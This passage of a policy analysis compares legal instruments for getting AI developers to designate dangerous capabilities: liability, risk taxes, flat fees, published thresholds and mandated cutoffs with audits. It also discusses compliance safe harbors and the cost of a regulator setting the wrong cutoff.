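| Instrument | What the state must know | Developer's cutoff | Main way of failing | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who caused the harm, and how much | 4.8% if victims always win, 21% if they win a tenth of the time | The company can't pay, or victims can't prove their case | Weak where the developer has few assets |
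| Tax of *p* × $24 billion | *H*, *a*, *b* and *p* | 2.0%, or 13% if the developer reports a tenth of *p* | Understated *p* | Covers foreign models sold in the country |
| Flat fee of $471 million | The developer's own costs and the right cutoff | 2.0% | Small errors in the fee, and a burden on harmless models | Same as the tax |
| Published thresholds | Whether the developer follows its own framework | 33% | The developer chooses a convenient threshold | Anyone abroad can read the framework |
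| Mandated cutoff with audits | The cost ratio and *p* | 2.0% | A wrong cutoff or a compliant auditor | Covers foreign models sold in the country, but not downloaded weights |

A country that counts only domestic losses would set its tax or mandate to reach the national cutoff. The host country with a 6% cutoff would choose a tax of *p* × $6.8 billion instead of *p* × $24 billion.

When a developer faces both a mandate and liability, it declares a capability dangerous at whichever cutoff is lower. A 5% mandate would protect the public where victims seldom win in court, and liability would still cover dangers that the regulator hadn't thought of. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that a regulator should set a laxer standard when liability also applies, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard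 requires. In a 2023 version of their paper about AI, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing achieved the best outcome alone. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close when tests were cheap, even if developers could pay only limited damages.

A tax is harder to combine with liability because the developer can pay twice for the same risk. If expected damages have already raised the developer's loss when it misses a capability from $1 billion to $10 billion, the right tax rate falls from $24 billion to $15 billion. Keeping the old rate would lower the cutoff to 1.4%, which is a fairly small error.

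#### Should compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

Developers would like a guarantee that they can't be sued if they follow the rules. It would make their costs more predictable and remove the fear that a designation will become evidence against them. If the mandated cutoff is right, the guarantee does no harm in the running example and prevents the excess caution that full damages would cause.

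If the mandated cutoff is wrong, guaranteeing that compliance protects the developer from liability makes things worse. Suppose the regulator sets the cutoff at 20%, but liability alone would lead the developer to designate a capability as dangerous at 4.8%. The developer would still designate at 4.8% without the guarantee, but waits until 20% with it. The guarantee also removes the developer's reason to look for dangers that the rules don't mention. Shavell opposed full protection because some companies should do more than a general rule requires.

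American law normally treats compliance with a safety standard as evidence of care, but not as a bar to lawsuits. Courts have gone further for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims over a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration had examined in detail and approved. In 1996 it had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the agency had let onto the market because it resembled an older one. The same distinction would suit AI. A developer whose model had passed a thorough government examination would have some claim to protection, perhaps only from punitive damages, unless it had hidden test results. Merely following a framework it wrote itself would not entitle a developer to that protection.

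#### If the regulator chooses the wrong cutoff

A mandated cutoff still helps even if it is somewhat too high. If models' probabilities were spread evenly, a mandate at 10% would remove about 93% of the extra loss caused by the developer's 33% cutoff, even though 10% is five times the social cutoff.

A cutoff that is too low could cost a great deal, because most models may be nearly harmless. If the regulator required designation at a 0.1% probability of danger, designating a model at 0.5% would waste about $0.75 billion in expectation. Nineteen such designations would cost about as much as clearing one model at 30%. A regulator may well set the cutoff too low, since the public would blame it for an epidemic but would probably never hear about a medicine that arrived late. It could also set the cutoff too high if the companies it oversees have captured it, and Faivre and Cen expect well-funded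 AI companies to lobby for weak rules.

A mistaken mandate applies to every developer, whereas one company's bad judgement affects only its own models. The mistake can also take longer to correct. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice in four months, and a legislature could hardly move that fast. Instead of fixing the threshold itself, a law could set how many times worse it is to miss a dangerous capability than to declare a harmless one dangerous. An agency could then turn that ratio into tests and pass marks, and update them as models, safeguards and their costs change.
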